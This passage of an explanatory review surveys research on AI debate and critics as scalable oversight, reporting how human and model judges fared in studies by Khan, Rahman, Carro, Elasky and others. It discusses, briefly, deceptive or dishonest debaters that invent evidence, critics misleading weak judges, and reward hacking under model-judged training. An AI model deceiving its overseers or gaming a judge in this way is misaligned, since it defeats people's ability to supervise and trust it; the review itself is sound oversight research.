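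The judges' confidence also helped indicate which verdicts were right. When they read finished debates, they were at least 75% confident in about two-thirds of their verdicts, and 94% of those were right. A developer could accept these verdicts and spend more effort on the rest.

However, people would probably have done slightly better by accepting GPT-4-Turbo's own answers, since it was right 92.5% of the time on similar questions when it could read the story. Debate is more useful if a model might lie when asked directly, but Khan's team did not test such a model. They also warned that debate might not work with deceptive models, because RLHF had made their own models tend towards honesty.

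### What happens as debaters become more persuasive?

If debate is to work on more capable systems, better debaters should make judges more accurate, not easier to fool. To test this, Khan and colleagues created 20 debaters of varying skill from four models. Some picked the best of several drafts, and others revised their arguments after criticism. The debaters competed in a tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and the team rated them on the Elo scale used in chess. The chance that debater 1 beats debater 2 is

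P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

where E₁ and E₂ are their ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

The team also gave each debater two ratings, one for defending the right answer and one for defending the wrong answer. Debaters were more persuasive when they were right, and this advantage was larger for stronger debaters. The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself, and the judge was more accurate when the debaters were more skilled.

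With single advisers, by contrast, the judge became less accurate as the advisers became more persuasive, because their arguments for wrong answers improved more than their arguments for right ones. Khan's team suspected that RLHF had already made the models good at arguing for right answers, so they had more room to improve at arguing for wrong ones.

These results matter for training because a developer can reward a model for winning debates without knowing which answers are right. But all the tournament's judges were models, so it doesn't show that people would also become more accurate as debaters improved. The result also depends on the software that checked quotations. Khan's team expected that without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different story that supported its answer.

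### Judges who already have a view

People often have strong opinions on health or politics before they hear a debate, unlike the judges in the story experiments, and they may accept whichever argument fits those opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on judges with opposing views of COVID-19. They surveyed 650 people on Prolific and selected 34 who held mainstream scientific views and 34 who were sceptical of them.

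The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles, for example that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. They first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposing positions or a single copy that defended the wrong answer half of the time. After three rounds, they answered again. The judges completed 448 sessions with each method, and a session took about 11 minutes on average.

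| Judges | Before and after a debate | Before and after a single adviser | Debate's lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Its lead over the single adviser was larger among mainstream judges (15.2 points, the figure the paper's summary emphasises) because the adviser made them less accurate. The 4.7-point lead among sceptics could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

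Mainstream judges seem to have trusted the AI more than the sceptics did. When a single adviser argued against an answer they had got right, 39.5% of mainstream judges kept it, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. Mainstream judges were less often misled in debates, where they went from a right answer to a wrong one 8.6% of the time, compared with 22.9% in sessions with a single adviser.

It was less clear that debate was better at correcting mistakes. Of the judges who started out wrong but at least 70% confident, a third changed their minds after a debate and 42% after talking to a single adviser, a difference that could be due to chance. Mainstream judges who stayed wrong became about 20 points more confident with an adviser and 10 points more confident with a debate. Recchia and colleagues had similarly found that people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in the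 wrong ones.

The two groups were almost equally accurate at the start, which makes this a weaker test of prejudice than it seems. If their general views had strongly affected their answers, the sceptics should have done much worse. Many of the claims were apparently too specific for people to judge from their overall opinion of masks or vaccines.

The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgments of claims about climate change. It reports that debate beat a single adviser by 4 to 10 points across the two topics, COVID-19 and climate. The lead was 10 points on COVID-19, so it was presumably about 4 on climate.

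In their October 2026 study, Carro and colleagues instead chose questions on which a mistaken general belief would lead to specific mistakes. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably assume that a supersonic plane that crashed in 2000 was on a test flight, when it was on a commercial one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated such questions in three short turns each. The researchers recruited 507 people on Prolific and divided them among five versions of the experiment. Each person judged one debate or questioned one adviser.

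Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028), but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a single adviser. This supports Rahman's finding, using newer debaters and different topics. However, the debate group happened to start ten points lower, and some of its gain could have come from unsure people guessing again. With roughly 100 people in each group, the final gap of about nine points could easily be luck.

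Even after a debate, people were not much more accurate than chance, and their confidence was a less reliable guide to whether they were right than in Khan's experiment. Judges who were at least 85% confident were right only 75% of the time. Combining several people's answers and giving more weight to the confident ones brought accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate among themselves did not help.

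Carro's judges had to assess scientific claims from arguments alone, with no story and no software to confirm that quotations were real. This setup is closer than Khan's to supervising an AI that knows more than its supervisor, and may be one reason Carro's judges did so much worse. However, no specialists checked the researchers' true and false statements.

### Can a model take the human judge's place?

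Human experiments are slow and hard to run on questions that require real skill. Khan's took more than a thousand hours of judges' time. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes pilots in which people who had never programmed judged debates about what a piece of code would output. The researchers dropped the project, mainly because GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus could not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions.

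Many researchers therefore use a weaker model as the judge. For their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues covered nine tasks with about five million calls to language models, far more than they could have asked of people. But a weaker model is a good substitute for a person only if debate affects both in the same way. These results come from experiments that tested both:

| Study | Judge | Accuracy without the debate | Accuracy with it |
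|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Model | 48% | 76% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate helped people and models equally in Khan's experiment, where neither had read the story. In Carro's, the models had probably learned most of the facts in training, so they had little to gain from debate, and their results can't show how it affects people who don't know the answers. Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, though not significantly, and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

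Rahman and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o judge more like a person by giving it the age, education, politics and COVID-19 views of each human judge. With these personas, it was right 77.3% of the time after a debate, or 78.5% if the debaters also knew the persona. People were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time. They concluded that models with personas might be better supervisors than people.

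The personas made GPT-4o more accurate, but they didn't make it a good imitation of the human judges. After a debate, GPT-4o with a persona gave the same answer as the person it was imitating 66% of the time. Two judges with these accuracy rates would agree on about 61% of true-or-false claims even if their mistakes were unrelated. GPT-4o without a persona agreed with people slightly more often, 68% of the time, although unrelated mistakes would have produced only 58%.

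Carro's team also told models to hold the false general beliefs that some of their human judges held. When assigned such a belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. The team instructed the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough. A model's resistance to the arguments may therefore reflect how it balanced those instructions, and tell us little about people who really believe something false.

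### When does a critic help a weaker model?

Kenton's team also tested the kind of adviser Roger had recommended, which chooses the answer it defends. AI judges found this adviser equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. When a second model argued against the chosen answer, judges accepted right answers slightly less often but rejected wrong ones much more often. Training the adviser on judges' approval could therefore reinforce its mistakes, and an opponent would reduce that risk. More capable debaters also made judges more accurate, but the effect was smaller than in Khan's experiment.

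*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines more closely when a second model is useful. One model solves a problem, and a critic says whether it agrees with the solution and why. A weaker model sees the problem, the solution and the discussion, and decides whether the solution is correct. All the problems had solutions that a program could check. They were programming tasks and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must work out the rule behind a pattern of coloured squares.

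Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics problems and gave these gains in the judge's accuracy compared with a model that defended its solution without a critic:

| Stronger model and judge | Puzzles | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +10.8 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +10.9 | Not tested | Not tested |
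| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Not tested | +7.6 | +2.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Not tested | +1.3 (could be chance) | +5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Not tested | +0.6 (could be chance) | +1.5 (could be chance) |

On code and puzzles, the critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. When the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge at telling them apart, and the judge tested the solution much less often once it had the critic's opinion to summarise. The researchers tested only a few pairs of models, so they could not separate the effects of these two conditions from those of general ability.

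Some of the benefit of debate came from undoing the harm of a one-sided defence. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, accepted every solution that Opus 4.6 defended, right or wrong. On mathematics, gpt-oss-20B did as well when it saw only the solution as when it saw a full debate. The critic's first statement provided nearly all the benefit of debate.

Elasky and colleagues suspected that judges were often "rubber stamping" the critic's verdict, because they did much worse when the critic was wrong, though those questions were probably also harder. Rubber stamping is a serious problem if the critic might be dishonest. One commenter objected that because the critic could agree with the solution, the setup was a grader with extra help, not adversarial debate. The results show that a second opinion from a more capable and broadly honest model is useful, but not that a weak judge can resist a critic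 that is trying to mislead it.

A weaker judge doesn't always benefit less from debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes experiments that used a model's verdicts in place of human ratings during training. To weaken the judge, the researchers turned off its step-by-step reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. This judge did better with a criticism than without one, and better still when the criticized model could respond. In early tests, a judge without these limits gained nothing from the response. So a judge that can't work through a problem may need more of the debate. Elasky's weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, was weak in a different way and made basic arithmetic mistakes even when checking an argument.

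### Asking the experts to settle it themselves

Researchers have also begun to question the format of free-form debate, as in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026). *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cooperative alternative in which two models start with different answers to a question. In each round they look for the crux, the specific claim or reasoning step they disagree on, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or run out of rounds, and a weaker model reads the discussion and gives a final answer.

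On three sets of expert-level questions, including GPQA, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. Accuracy could rise like this even if judges got no better at assessing arguments. Suppose a judge can only guess when two experts disagree. In a debate between a right answer and a wrong one, the judge will be right 50% of the time. If the experts can change their minds, they might agree on the right answer in half of the cases, agree on the wrong one in a fifth and still disagree in the rest. A judge who accepts whatever they agree on, and guesses when they disagree, will then be right 65% of the time (50% plus half of 30%).

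This method therefore depends on the experts moving towards the truth more often than away from it. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts generally reason reliably and follow instructions, and say that a fundamentally dishonest model could defeat either method. The alternative looks useful for getting better answers from cooperative models, but debate was meant to help when one of the experts might be lying.

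### What model judges share with hurried or uninformed people

Models and people who haven't read a story lack the same evidence, and a good quotation can help both. Both can also trust a one-sided case too much, as Opus 4.5 and most of Rahman's mainstream judges did. Some model judges summarised a critic's argument instead of checking it, as a hurried reader might.

Human and model judges are less alike in their other weaknesses. Khan's team found that model judges were strongly influenced by the order of the debaters and the length of their arguments, so they showed every debate in both orders and limited its length. Long arguments had also swayed Parrish's human judges, but people can also get tired, and they may care about being right on a subject such as vaccines. With more time, a hurried person may find a mistake that a small model would probably still miss because it can't do the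 arithmetic. A large model may be able to answer the question correctly before the debate starts.

Adding more judges also has a different effect when the judges are AI models rather than people. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and Carro's panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, those in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time and those in the majority 8%, but the discussion did not improve their accuracy. Discussion did raise accuracy, from 58% to 64%, in panels of seven that mixed models from different companies and gave them different personas. People already differ from one another, which may be why combining their separate votes raised accuracy in the same study, while combining the votes of identical models did not reliably do so.
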